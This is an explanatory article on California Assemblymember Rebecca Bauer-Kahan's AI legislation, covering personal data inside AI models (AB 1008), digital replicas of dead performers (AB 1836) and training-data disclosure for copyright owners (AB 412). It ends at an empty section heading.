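# Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on AI: personal data, digital replicas, copyright and frontier safety

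## Her committee, and personal data inside AI models (AB 1008)

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan is a Democrat from Orinda in the California State Assembly, the lower house of the state's legislature. She chairs its Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (the Privacy committee), which hears bills on AI, data and consumer law. She was chair by April 2024, and the committee's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), a paper for a June 2026 hearing, still lists her as chair. Her own AI bills cover personal data inside models (Assembly Bill, or AB, 1008), computer-generated replicas of dead performers (AB 1836) and copyrighted training material (AB 412). Her committee also handled two Senate bills on the safety of the largest models, SB 1047 and SB 53. She is also known for two bills in the committee's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025): AB 1018, on automated systems that help decide matters such as jobs and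 housing, and AB 1064, which dealt with children's use of companion chatbots and was vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom.

A California bill normally goes first to a policy committee, which votes on its substance, and then to an appropriations committee, which considers its cost. Appropriations committees place many bills on a "suspense file" and pass or hold them at a single hearing. A bill that passes both committees goes to a vote of the full house and, if it passes, repeats the process in the other house. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes. The governor then signs the bill, vetoes it or lets it become law without signing it.

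Before each hearing, the committee's staff publish an analysis that explains the bill, lists its supporters and opponents, and often proposes amendments. When Bauer-Kahan brings a bill to the Privacy committee, staff who work for her write the analysis, so it is not neutral. The committee's analysis of another of her bills, *AB 3204 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), compares AI products to black holes.

AB 1008 avoided this problem because it took an unusual route through the legislature, which LegiScan's *CA AB1008* records vote by vote. It began in February 2023 as a conservation bill, went through the Water, Parks and Wildlife Committee and passed the Assembly 61–15. A year later, while it was in the Senate, Bauer-Kahan replaced its contents with privacy provisions. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the new text 9–2, the Senate passed it 29–9, the Assembly agreed 55–15 on 31 August 2024, and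 Newsom signed it on 28 September. Her own committee never heard the bill, and the Assembly voted on the privacy text only once. The fullest staff paper on it therefore comes from the Senate Judiciary Committee, though that committee was not entirely detached from the bill either, since its chair, Thomas Umberg, presented it on the Senate floor.

### What AB 1008 added to the law

The legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) in 2018, and voters expanded it in 2020. It applies to larger businesses, such as those with yearly revenue above $25 million, a figure the state adjusts. It gives Californians the right to know what personal information a business holds about them, to have it deleted in certain circumstances, to correct it and to opt out of its sale. These rights cover only personal information, which is roughly anything that someone could reasonably link, directly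 or indirectly, to a particular person or household. The Act excludes publicly available information, lawfully obtained truthful information of public concern, and data that a business has stripped of identities or combined into group totals.

Generative AI fits this scheme badly. It produces text, images, audio or video resembling its training data, the material it learned from. Training adjusts the model weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. Nobody can look up an address in a file of weights as they could in a spreadsheet, but the model may still give the right address when asked.

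The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) deals with this by listing formats in which personal information "can exist". The list covers physical formats, such as vinyl records, ordinary digital files, and "abstract digital formats": compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The bill creates no new right, deadline or penalty, but if an AI system is a format for personal information, existing rights apply to the personal information in it.

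The version of 10 June 2024 went further in two places. It named "the model weights of artificial neural networks" instead of AI systems. It also removed data that a company had scraped from websites, meaning gathered by automated mass extraction, from the "publicly available" exception, so that scraped data about a person would count as personal information. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) quotes Bauer-Kahan's reason for the scraping clause, which was that stolen records end up online. She cited a leak of more than 26 billion records in January 2024 and the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit bureau, which exposed the data of 147 million people, including social security numbers, birth dates and addresses. Companies train their models on text from the internet, and a model may then repeat one person's details to another.

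Sixteen trade groups opposed this version, including groups for insurers, estate agents, advertisers and technology companies, and the committee received no timely letter in support. The opponents wrote that model weights are mathematical values from which a company cannot extract or return one person's record, so it could not answer a request for access or deletion. They also objected to the scraping clause, arguing that public information does not become private because a machine collected it, and that a law saying otherwise would violate the First Amendment right to receive and spread information. Bauer-Kahan gave way on both points in early July. She replaced the reference to model weights with one to AI systems "capable of outputting" personal information, which the committee's staff presented as a clarification for confused opponents. She also dropped the scraping clause.

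She probably gave up more with the second concession. Changing "weights" to "systems" left room to dispute the meaning, and the companies might still lose that dispute. Dropping the scraping clause left several classes of data outside the Act: government records, material that a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media lawfully made public, and facts passed on by someone to whom the person had told them without restricting the audience. Training sets often come from such sources. Breached records are a harder case because nobody made them lawfully public, but a business only needs a reasonable basis for believing that someone did.

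### Is a language model like a zip file?

Bauer-Kahan's argument for reaching inside models runs roughly like this:

1. A compressed file of personal data is still personal data.
2. A language model can work as a form of compression.
3. So the CCPA should cover a language model as it covers a zip file.

Nobody in the dispute rejects the claim about compressed files. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) requested a veto on behalf of itself and seven other business groups, but it insisted that the CCPA had always protected information whether a company kept it in a shoebox, a database or the cloud.

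Bauer-Kahan based her claim about language models on "Language Modeling Is Compression", a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta AI. She gave the example that a business could use ChatGPT or Llama to compress personal information and send it to a buyer, and said the CCPA should apply as if the business had sent a compressed spreadsheet. The Chamber replied that she had misread the paper. The paper examines how well an already trained model can compress other material, and it does not conclude that AI systems are compressed copies of their training data.

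The Chamber has the stronger argument here. A language model predicts what comes next in a text, and good predictions can be used to compress it. The sender records only how the real text differs from the prediction, and a receiver with the same model can rebuild the original exactly. But the personal data is in the resulting small file, which is separate from the model. The model serves as the zip program, which doesn't contain anyone's address. The CCPA would have covered the sale in Bauer-Kahan's example anyway.

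She needed a different claim, that a model keeps pieces of its training data in recoverable form. She made that claim too, arguing that generative models can reproduce large segments of what they trained on and pointing to the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. The evidence supports her on this point. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, a staff memo for the state's privacy agency, Mahoney (2024) cited an Indiana University experiment. Researchers fed names and email addresses of New York Times reporters into ChatGPT's programming interface and could then get reporters' addresses out of it. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit that studies data regulation, cited work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who in 2021 extracted training data from language models by deliberate attack.

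Both demonstrations are old for this field, and neither measures how often an ordinary user who types in a private person's name gets that person's real address. That rate matters a good deal for judging how serious the problem is, but much less for applying the statute, because a system that gives out one address is "capable of outputting" it.

The Chamber's other objection, that model weights "are just numbers", is weak because a photograph on a phone and an encrypted file are also just numbers. AB 1008 lists encrypted files as a format personal information can take, and the Chamber does not dispute that. Hamburg's data protection authority, which enforces European privacy law in that German state, made a more careful version of the argument in a July 2024 discussion paper. Training breaks text into fragments, called tokens, and turns them into numbers that represent how the fragments relate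 to one another. In the authority's view, this process removes concrete references to individuals and leaves general patterns, so a language model stores no personal data and nobody can demand access to or deletion from the model itself. It added that no one can ever fully reconstruct the training set from a model.

The Future of Privacy Forum noted that this last point does not contradict Bauer-Kahan. A model that cannot reproduce its whole training set may still reproduce one person's address. The point about patterns is harder to dismiss, but it concerns how the model stores information rather than what people can get out of it. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, which Francis, Do and Gray wrote for the Forum after Newsom signed the bill, contrasts it with the view of David Rosenthal, a technology lawyer. Rosenthal thinks a model holds personal data if the people who write the prompts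 and see the output can reasonably be expected to identify someone from it and have an interest in doing so. Under that test, the same model may hold personal data for one user but not for another.

California's wording is closer to Rosenthal's position than to Hamburg's, because it also focuses on output. But a model differs from a zip file, which returns the same data every time it is unzipped. A model asked for an address may give the right one, give a wrong one or refuse, depending on the prompt, and nobody can identify which numbers in the model hold the address. These differences suggest that deletion will be difficult, but they are weak evidence that the information is absent.

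### Systems, models and the agency's view

The July amendment introduced an ambiguity. AB 1008 applies to AI "systems", but neither the bill nor the rest of the CCPA defines the term. A model is the trained weights and the program that runs them. A system usually also includes what a company builds around the model, such as the user interface and the filters that check its answers. If a filter reliably blocks an address that the model would otherwise give, the system arguably no longer contains personal information, because it cannot output the address. But the filter would make no difference if the law applied to the model alone.

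The omission is strange, since Bauer-Kahan had a standard definition of "artificial intelligence" available. Her AB 2885, also a 2024 law, added one to various parts of California's codes, according to the Privacy committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary*. The Chamber complained that every other AI bill of the session had used that definition. It would not have distinguished systems from models either, but a sentence that did so would have settled more than the list of formats did.

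A good deal of money depends on whether a model contains personal information. Francis and colleagues pointed out that if it does, buying or licensing the model carries the same obligations as buying or licensing a large database of personal information. Output filters would be little help to a company that publishes its model's weights, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters.

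The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the CCPA alongside the state's attorney general, held that AB 1008 did not change the law. Mahoney, the agency's deputy director for policy, called the bill a "helpful reiteration of existing law" on the grounds that personal information in an AI system had always been personal information, so businesses already had to honour requests to see it, delete it, correct it or stop its sale. The agency then voted to support the bill. The Chamber also believed that the CCPA had always applied to every format, but it wanted a veto because it denied that a model is a format of personal information. Because the two sides disagreed about what existing law was, appealing to it cannot settle whether the CCPA covers models. Francis and colleagues found no detailed analysis of the model itself in the agency's July 2024 letter on the bill, and concluded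 that the agency and the attorney general would have to decide the question through guidance, regulations or enforcement.

### One woman's address

Suppose a company's chatbot tells anyone who asks where a Californian woman lives, and she asks the company to make it stop. The company is large enough that the CCPA applies to it.

Whether the Act covers the address depends on where the company got it. If it came from county property records, AB 1008 does not help her, because the bill extends the formats personal information can take, and publicly available information is not personal information. If it came from the company's own customer files, the Act covers it, and the company could do several things.

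**An output filter** checks what the chatbot is about to say and blocks her address. It is quick and cheap, and it gives her what she asked for. But the model itself is unchanged, so a prompt that gets past the filter may still produce the address. The filter also fits poorly with a request for deletion, because the company must keep her address, or some form of it, to know what to block.

**Retraining** the model from scratch without her data removes the address properly, provided no other copy remains in the training set, but it is far out of proportion to one request. In their paper on AB 3204, the Privacy committee's staff put the original training of GPT-4 at four to seven months. The CCPA gives a business 45 days to act on a deletion request, with one possible extension of 45 days.

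**"Unlearning"** covers methods that alter a finished model to remove particular information. Those staff wrote in April 2024 that removal without retraining was impossible. Later that year, Francis and colleagues described research on unlearning as at an early stage, which seems fairer. If unlearning works, it does most of what retraining does at a fraction of the cost. But the company would have difficulty proving that the address is gone, since a model that no longer gives it in response to an obvious question may still reveal it when prompted more cleverly.

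AB 1008 names none of these. The best clue to what its backers expected is the Assembly's floor analysis of 31 August 2024. Francis and colleagues report that it listed four ways to comply: filtering inputs and outputs, leaving the person's data out of training, fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) so that it stops giving the information, and editing its weights directly. Because filtering is on that list and the statute's wording is about output, a company that installs a good filter has a respectable case that it has done enough. But the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit advised in *California Legislature Clarifies Privacy Obligations For AI Models* (2024) that a deletion request might oblige a business to retrain or fine-tune. It suggested suppressing the information at once and retraining every 90 days, but conceded that this would likely be feasible only for smaller models that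 a company runs itself.

The company would have more difficulty if she had asked to see what the model holds about her, because a filter that blocks answers can't produce a record. The company could put questions about her to its own model and send her the replies, but some of them might be invented. For access requests, the trade groups have a strong argument that the law requires something unworkable.

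### The wider deletion right of 2027

If the company instead got the woman's address from a leaked customer list on some website, and had no good reason to think the list was lawfully public, then through the end of 2026 she has no right to have it deleted. Bauer-Kahan described this situation when she argued for the bill. Whether or not AI is involved, the CCPA's deletion right covers only information that a business collected *from* the consumer, and this company got hers from somebody else. Her rights to see the data, correct it and opt out of its sale also cover information from third parties.

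SB 923, by Senator Becker, closes the gap by extending deletion to information that a business collected "from or about" the consumer. The privacy agency, CalPrivacy, sponsored the bill and called the old rule a loophole in *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026). Newsom signed it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), and CalMatters reports that it became Chapter 482 of the 2026 statutes on 27 September. The bill sets no start date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's default rule, according to Sourcepoint's *California's 2027 Privacy Bills Explained (SB 923, SB 690, and AB 2561)* (2026), which was published before the signing.

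SB 923 may matter more to AI companies than AB 1008 did, since so much training data comes from third parties. The bill also makes output filters easier to defend. A business that got a consumer's information from someone else may keep a record of her deletion request and the minimum data needed to ensure that her information "remains deleted" from its records. The drafters seem to have been thinking of marketing data that companies buy, but a chatbot's blocklist fits the description well enough. The clause leaves open whether a model's weights count as "records". If they do, a company that only filters the model's output has not deleted her information, even if it keeps such a list.

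The wider right does not cover publicly available information, so it does not help the woman whose address is in the property records. A company may also refuse to delete information it reasonably needs for purposes such as security, legal obligations or the exercise of free speech, and a chatbot's operator might well cite free speech.

In 2024 Bauer-Kahan also tried to regulate the use of personal data to train AI models. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2877* (2024) would have barred developers, with some exceptions, from training AI on the personal information of children under 16 without the consent of the child or a parent. Even with consent, developers would have had to remove identities and merge the data first. AB 3204 would have required "data digesters", organisations that trained AI on the personal data of 1,000 or more people or households, to register each year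 with the privacy agency and disclose the kinds of data they had used. AB 2877 died in the Senate Appropriations Committee, and AB 3204 died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

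## Digital replicas of dead performers (AB 1836)

AB 1836 covers the voices and faces of performers who have died. Newsom signed it on 17 September 2024, eleven days before he signed AB 1008, the bill on personal data. It amended California's law on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. A company that wants to print an actor's photograph on a mug, for example, needs the actor's permission.

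### Who owns a dead actor's face

Section 3344 of California's Civil Code covers the right of publicity for living people. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court decided a case about the actor Bela Lugosi that some people read as ending the right at death. The legislature responded in 1984 with what is now section 3344.1, which gave heirs the right for 50 years. A 1999 law extended this to 70 years, according to the history in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024).

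Section 3344.1 protects a "deceased personality", meaning anyone whose name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness had commercial value at the time of death or because of the death, even if the person never made money from it. The right is property, so its owner can sell it or leave it in a will. Otherwise it goes to the surviving spouse, children and grandchildren, or to the parents if there are none of these. The right ends if none of these relatives survive.

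Heirs who together hold more than half of the right can exercise it for everyone. If a singer leaves a widow and two children, the widow has half and each child has a quarter. She can license the singer's voice with one child's agreement, but the two children can't license it without her. Heirs must also register their claim with California's Secretary of State, and they cannot recover damages for any use before they register.

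Before AB 1836, the right covered only goods and advertising, and it exempted plays, books, films, songs and other "expressive works". A company needed permission to put the comedian George Carlin on a mug, but arguably not to release a new comedy special in his voice. The media company Dudesy released an hour-long special of this kind, made with AI and titled "George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead". Carlin's executor and the company Main Sequence (2024) sued under section 3344.1, among other laws. The parties settled within months and Dudesy agreed to take the special down, so no court decided whether the exemption protected it.

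AB 1836 revived an idea that was 25 years old, though AI had made it far more pressing. In 1999, Fred Astaire's widow and the Screen Actors Guild sponsored a bill after a court allowed a company to use clips of Astaire in dance-lesson videos. One version covered works that altered a dead celebrity's likeness with digital technology "now known or hereafter developed", but the legislature removed that clause after film studios objected. The Privacy committee's *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), a paper by Bauer-Kahan's own staff, recounts this history. That history seems to contradict her argument that no one had anticipated AI that could re-animate the dead when California wrote its laws on artists' rights.

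### What AB 1836 prohibits

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024), a person is liable if all of the following are true:

1. The person produces, distributes or makes available a digital replica of a deceased personality's voice or likeness.
2. The replica is in an expressive audiovisual work or a sound recording.
3. Whoever holds the right did not consent beforehand.
4. No exception applies.

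A "digital replica" is a highly realistic, computer-generated imitation that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or appearance. It must be part of a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission in which the person either did not perform or gave a performance whose "fundamental character" has been materially altered. The definition excludes sampling, remixing and remastering authorised by the copyright holder.

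The damages are $10,000 or the rights holder's actual losses, whichever is greater. The clause does not require the defendant to have known that the replica was unauthorised. It also doesn't specify whether the $10,000 applies to each work, each replica or each copy. The winner of any action under section 3344.1 recovers its legal fees, so an estate that brings a weak claim could easily lose more than it hoped to gain.

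The bill has five exceptions:

- news, public affairs and sports broadcasts or accounts;
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody;
- portrayals of people as themselves in a documentary or in a historical or biographical manner, with "some degree of fictionalization", unless the maker intends viewers to take the work for an authentic recording in which the person took part, and they do;
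- fleeting or incidental uses;
- advertisements for works that fall under the other exceptions.

The drafters also left in place an old sentence, in subdivision (o), that limits liability under all of section 3344.1 to uses on goods or services, or in advertising or selling them. A studio could argue that a replica in a film is neither kind of use. A court would probably reject this argument because it would leave the new clause with almost no effect, but the legislature could have prevented the argument by amending that sentence.

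### How the text changed

SAG-AFTRA, the union for screen actors and other performers, was the bill's sponsor, meaning the outside group that promoted it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Media Coalition and the Motion Picture Association (MPA) opposed it. The Assembly first passed the bill 59–0, but Bauer-Kahan rewrote it several times to meet the opponents' objections.

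| | January 2024 | April 2024 | As signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is a replica?** | A digital simulation readily identifiable as the person | A simulation that a layperson could not readily tell from the real voice or likeness | A computer-generated, highly realistic representation readily identifiable as the person |
| **Which works?** | Audiovisual works and sound recordings, if the use relates to the person's work in life | Any expressive audiovisual work or sound recording | Same as April |
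| **Exceptions** | None for replicas | Five, but only as far as the First Amendment protects the use | Five, without that condition |
| **People portrayed as themselves** | No exception | Exempt in any audiovisual work, unless deceptive | Exempt in documentary, historical or biographical uses, unless deceptive |

The studios won their most useful concession in July. The MPA complained that the First Amendment condition made the exceptions worthless, because a film-maker would have to win a constitutional argument before relying on an exception. Bauer-Kahan agreed to delete the condition. But the same amendment narrowed the exception for people who appear as themselves, and the final definition of a replica, which came later, is broader than the one in April. Under it, a replica can count as highly realistic even if an attentive viewer can tell that it is fake.

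Another late addition lets record labels sue if they had an exclusive contract with a professional musician. In *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law*, the lawyer Nancy Wolff compares it to a provision in Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices and likenesses. California's version also lets "that individual" sue, which is odd because the statute is about dead people.

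### Four test cases

The actor Peter Cushing, who died in 1994, appeared as a *Star Wars* villain in *Rogue One* in 2016 with his estate's permission. If a studio did this today without permission, AB 1836 would make it liable. The biographical exception would not apply because Cushing would be playing a fictional character, and the exception for fleeting uses would not cover a leading part. Section 3344.1 no longer protects James Dean, whom a film company cast by digital replica in 2019, because protection lasts 70 years after death and he died in 1955.

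A documentary film-maker who recreates a dead singer's last rehearsal has made a digital replica but doesn't need consent. The documentary exception applies unless the film-maker intends to pass the scene off as an authentic recording and succeeds. A caption identifying the scene as a reconstruction should prevent that.

AB 1836's parody exception covers a realistic clip that mocks a dead politician's speeches, even if the clip deceives viewers. But the statute doesn't define parody, so it can be hard to decide what qualifies. The Carlin special was comedy, but it imitated his act and was presented as more of the same, so Dudesy would have had a weak claim to the exception.

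A lifelike video of a private person, such as a neighbour's dead mother, fits the definition of a digital replica. But her family has no claim under AB 1836, however cruel the video is, because her likeness had no commercial value and so she was not a "deceased personality". The family might have a claim if her death had made her likeness valuable, as a notorious murder could.

### Rothman's criticisms

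In *California Considers a Digital Replica Law for the Dead*, the law professor Jennifer Rothman (2024) criticised the bill's January version, and amendments dealt with several of her points. She worried that its definition of a digital replica could include a recording of a real concert, a remastered album or a living actor's impression of a dead person. The final text excludes the concert because the singer actually performed, authorised remastering because the bill exempts it, and an ordinary filmed impression because no computer generated it. The January version also covered only uses related to the performer's work, and Rothman asked whether a singer's heirs could object to a fake video of the singer painting. They now can, because Bauer-Kahan dropped that requirement.

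Rothman's example of *Forrest Gump* is still a difficult case under the final text. The film altered old footage so that its fictional hero could meet famous people of the past, and she thought a replica law should not restrict such scenes. April's text would have exempted them fairly clearly, since the famous people appear as themselves. Now a film-maker would have to argue that a comic drama portrays them in a "historical" manner or that their appearances are fleeting. That argument might well succeed, but it is less secure than the one available under April's text.

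Her deeper objections concern section 3344.1 as a whole, and AB 1836 answers none of them:

- Only people with commercially valuable identities have the right, although other families may be just as distressed by a replica.
- Owners can sell the right to unrelated companies, which gives those companies a reason to prey on ageing celebrities. Letting record labels sue probably makes this worse.
- Estate tax treats the right as property and values it at its most profitable use, so heirs may have to commercialise a relative to pay the bill.

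How serious these objections are depends on what the law is for. Limiting the right to famous people and letting them sell it makes sense if the law protects an investment in fame, but not if it protects the wishes of the dead and their families. Supporters used both justifications. In *Governor Newsom Signs AB 1836 to Protect Deceased Performers from AI Exploitation*, a press release from Bauer-Kahan's office, she said that people and their estates should control their likeness "and profit from it". SAG-AFTRA wrote of relatives who want to say that a performer would not have wanted their likeness used this way. The statute fits Bauer-Kahan's argument about profit much better than the union's argument about relatives.

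### The free-speech objection

The MPA argued that the First Amendment allows a state to restrict films about real people only for a compelling reason, and that California had none, because the dead have no jobs to lose and American law does not let anyone sue for defaming them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, added that the bill would protect no living person and would benefit only people hoping to "grow rich" from the identities of the dead.

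The Privacy committee's staff replied with a test that the California Supreme Court set in 2001 in a case about Three Stooges T-shirts. An artist may use a celebrity's likeness if the work transforms it into something new, but a literal copy that trades on the celebrity's fame gets no protection. Under this test, a comic book could include two musicians drawn as half-human, half-worm creatures, but a games company could not show realistic avatars of the band No Doubt on stage without the band's agreement, even in a setting like outer space. The staff reasoned that a lifelike replica of a dead star doing what made the star famous is more like the avatars than the comic book characters.

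The studios' best precedent was a 2016 case in which a federal appeals court rejected an army sergeant's claim over the film *The Hurt Locker*. The staff answered that the sergeant was a private person who had not built a commercially valuable persona. The distinction is fair, but none of these cases involved a realistic replica of a dead actor in a feature film. The staff admitted that applying old doctrines to the new technology was "at best, uncertain".

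SAG-AFTRA had a better answer to the MPA's point about jobs. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee that living actors would have to compete with digital clones of dead ones. But AB 1836 allows estates to license clones, so the law only makes them more expensive to use.

### Sora 2 and the lawsuits since 2025

The law took effect on 1 January 2025. That autumn OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes realistic videos from written prompts, and users posted many videos of dead celebrities on social media. Axios's *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) described clips of Stephen Hawking doing tricks in his wheelchair and Martin Luther King Jr. stumbling through a speech. The radio station WYSU (2025) reported that Robin Williams's daughter Zelda had asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father.

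OpenAI promised living performers that it would use their likenesses only if they opted in, but Sora users could still depict the dead, as No Film School's *Sora 2 Bans Celebrity Deepfakes After SAG, Bryan Cranston Complaints* pointed out. In mid-October, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr., who died in 1968, after his daughter Bernice complained. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*, the company also let the estates of "recently deceased" public figures ask it to block those figures' likenesses, but it did not define "recently".

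AB 1836 has the opposite default. For 70 years after a person's death, it requires consent before anyone makes the video. King's heirs hold this right until 2038. OpenAI could argue that many of the clips are satire, or that the user who typed the prompt produced the replica. An estate would have a decent reply to the second argument, because the law also covers a person who "makes available" a replica. No estate appears to have tested either point in court, and the families got their concessions through public pressure.

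The lawsuits that estates have brought over dead celebrities' voices rely on other laws:

- Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola under the ELVIS Act in November 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025). The advertising agency had hired a human tribute singer, so there was no computer-generated replica for AB 1836 to cover.
- Druyan-Sagan Associates (2026), which owns the astronomer Carl Sagan's rights, sued the video company Luma AI over an advertisement containing about eight seconds of his voice. It claimed copyright infringement, false endorsement and unfair competition. The recording was real, so again AB 1836 was a poor fit.
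- Elvis Presley's rights holders sued the music generator Suno in a California federal court in November 2026, citing the ELVIS Act and copyright, according to Henderson (2026), in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*.

The Presley case looks closest to what Bauer-Kahan had in mind. The plaintiffs submitted nearly 50 recordings. Even if a court awarded $10,000 for each under AB 1836, the total would be less than $500,000, so the main risk for a large AI company is that the plaintiffs prove greater losses.

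### Replicas of the living

SB 1111, by Senator Angelique Ashby, became law on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 1111*, 2026). It adds digital replicas to section 3344, the publicity statute for living people, and to the crime of false impersonation. Its definition of a digital replica is very close to AB 1836's. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in 2025 because it required a consumer warning, according to the Privacy committee's *SB 1111 (Ashby)* (2026).

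Section 3344 protects private people as well as celebrities, so someone with no commercial fame can now rely on an explicit rule if a company puts a replica of them in an advertisement. That protection normally ends when the person dies. Section 3344 still has no specific clause on replicas in films, although the estates of dead celebrities are protected by one.

AB 2602, which Newsom signed on the same day as AB 1836, gives living performers some protection in films. It makes a contract clause unenforceable if the clause lets a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and was agreed without a lawyer or union representing the performer.

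## Telling copyright owners what a model was trained on (AB 412)

AB 412 would have let copyright owners ask AI companies whether they had used particular works to develop a generative model. Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025, and it passed the Assembly and two Senate committees but died in a third in August 2026. SAG-AFTRA, the union behind her bill on dead performers, co-sponsored it with the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors.

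### What artists can find out now

California already has a training data law, AB 2013, written by Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including whether those contain copyrighted material. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), an illustrator may learn from a summary where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it. But the law does not expressly require a list of works.

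*Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 412, concludes that an artist who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular work has to sue, which is slightly too strong because some training datasets are public. Bauer-Kahan told senators that a non-profit had searched such datasets for copyrighted images at a legislative hearing and got answers instantly. But outsiders can't search a company's private data.

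Bauer-Kahan made her best argument for the bill at a June 2026 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026). She said that even if courts allow companies to train on copyrighted songs, they will not allow a model to put out a song that sounds exactly like Taylor Swift. Swift can afford to sue to find out whether a company trained on her albums, she added, but the artists in the hearing room cannot.

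Copyright law strengthens this argument because an owner has to prove copying. Two people can each hold copyright in nearly identical works if they created them independently. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee staff explained, resemblance is not enough, and an owner without direct evidence of copying must also show that the other side had access to the work. Swift could do that easily because her songs are so widely heard. An illustrator with a small audience would struggle without a developer's admission that it had her drawings.

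### Who could have asked

The bill covered only "covered material", which means either of the following:

- a work registered, preregistered or indexed with the US Copyright Office;
- a sound recording from before 15 February 1972 that federal law still protects.

AB 412 excluded anything in the public domain. Copyright exists as soon as someone creates a work, but an owner must register the work before suing for infringement. The bill's definition therefore gave the right to ask about training data to roughly the people who could already sue. An illustrator who posted drawings online but never registered them would have had no right to ask under AB 412.

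A coalition of business groups complained that anyone who comments on a webpage acquires a copyright and could become a plaintiff. The complaint was mistaken, because almost nobody registers the copyright in a comment.

The definition would also have disappointed some of the bill's supporters. Dozens of artists queued at the hearings to back it, and many said they drew for film studios and games companies. An employer normally owns the copyright in what its employees draw, so only the employer could have sent a request for much of that work. Many voice actors don't own the recordings they make, so they couldn't have sent requests for them either.

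### From a catalogue to a question

The early bill would have made developers track and disclose every registered work they trained on, as Mullin (2025) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wrote in *California’s A.B. 412*. The version of 28 May 2026 still contained a weaker form of this duty. Developers would have had to document the covered material they knew they had used, make reasonable efforts to identify the rest, and record who owned it, according to *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026) by the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee.

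That version also relied on "fingerprints", compact codes that capture the distinctive features of a file so that a computer can recognise a copy without storing the original. Developers would have published the technical details owners needed to make compatible fingerprints, then checked these against their own datasets.

In June, Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop the catalogue and most of the technical rules. The final text, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), dates from 30 June and works like this:

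1. The developer puts a request form or similar mechanism on its website.
2. The owner proves her identity, signs the request and gives the registration numbers of one or more works.
3. The developer searches the training datasets and other records it keeps for "exact or substantially similar copies". The search must be able to catch works that someone has cropped, resized, excerpted or saved in another format.
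4. Within 30 days of the request, the developer sends the owner a list of the works it found.

An owner could ask about each model once a quarter, or sooner with important new information. A single request could cover any number of works. The developer had to keep the requests for as long as it used or offered the model commercially in California, and for five years afterward.

But the bill did not require developers to keep their training data. A company that had deleted a dataset and kept no other record of it could have truthfully answered that it had found nothing. The catalogue would have made this much harder, so Bauer-Kahan made a major concession when she dropped it.

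The final text exempted any model that met one of these conditions:

- The developer trained it only on datasets that it or a third party makes publicly available for free. Third-party datasets counted only if the developer disclosed them under AB 2013.
- Universities or government bodies developed it and use it solely for non-commercial research.
- The developer used no covered material.
- The developer owned all the covered material it used.
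- The developer had licensed all the covered material for the disclosed purpose of training generative AI.
- It serves only to operate aircraft in US airspace.

Read literally, the conditions on owned and licensed works can't be combined, so a film studio that trained a model partly on its own films and partly on licensed ones would have met neither. This was probably an oversight.

### An answer that comes 20 days late

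If a developer did not provide the information, the owner could sue for $1,000 per violation or actual losses, whichever was greater, plus legal fees. Each day after the 30-day deadline counted as a separate violation.

If an illustrator asked about ten drawings and the developer answered 20 days late, that would be 20 violations, or $20,000. The bill counted each day late as one violation, regardless of how many drawings the request covered.

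She would probably have collected nothing, though, because she had to notify the developer and wait 30 days before suing, and the developer could "cure" the violation by fixing the problem in that time. If she had sent the notice the day after the deadline and the developer had answered 19 days later, it would have owed her nothing. A company could therefore have ignored every request until a formal notice arrived. It would have faced penalties only if it ignored the notice too, and would then have owed about $30,000 by the time she could sue, plus $1,000 for each further day.

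Bauer-Kahan accepted the cure period at the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on 23 June, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026). She said the bill was meant to inform artists rather than penalise companies. Senator Roger Niello, the committee's Republican vice-chair, worried about opportunistic lawsuits like those that private enforcement has encouraged under disability access law. She replied that only owners of registered works could sue and that companies would have 30 days to respond first. Niello voted for the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Committee Roll Calls*.

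The business coalition feared that a developer would owe a penalty for each error in its list. The final text made that unlikely because it required a good-faith search, "reasonably calculated to produce accurate and complete results", and a list of the works that the search found. A developer that searched properly but missed one drawing would have had a strong defence.

Copyright owners had more reason to worry about errors. An illustrator wrongly told that her work had not been used in training would have had little way of discovering the mistake, and might have needed the expensive lawsuit that the bill was supposed to spare her.

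### Was compliance impossible?

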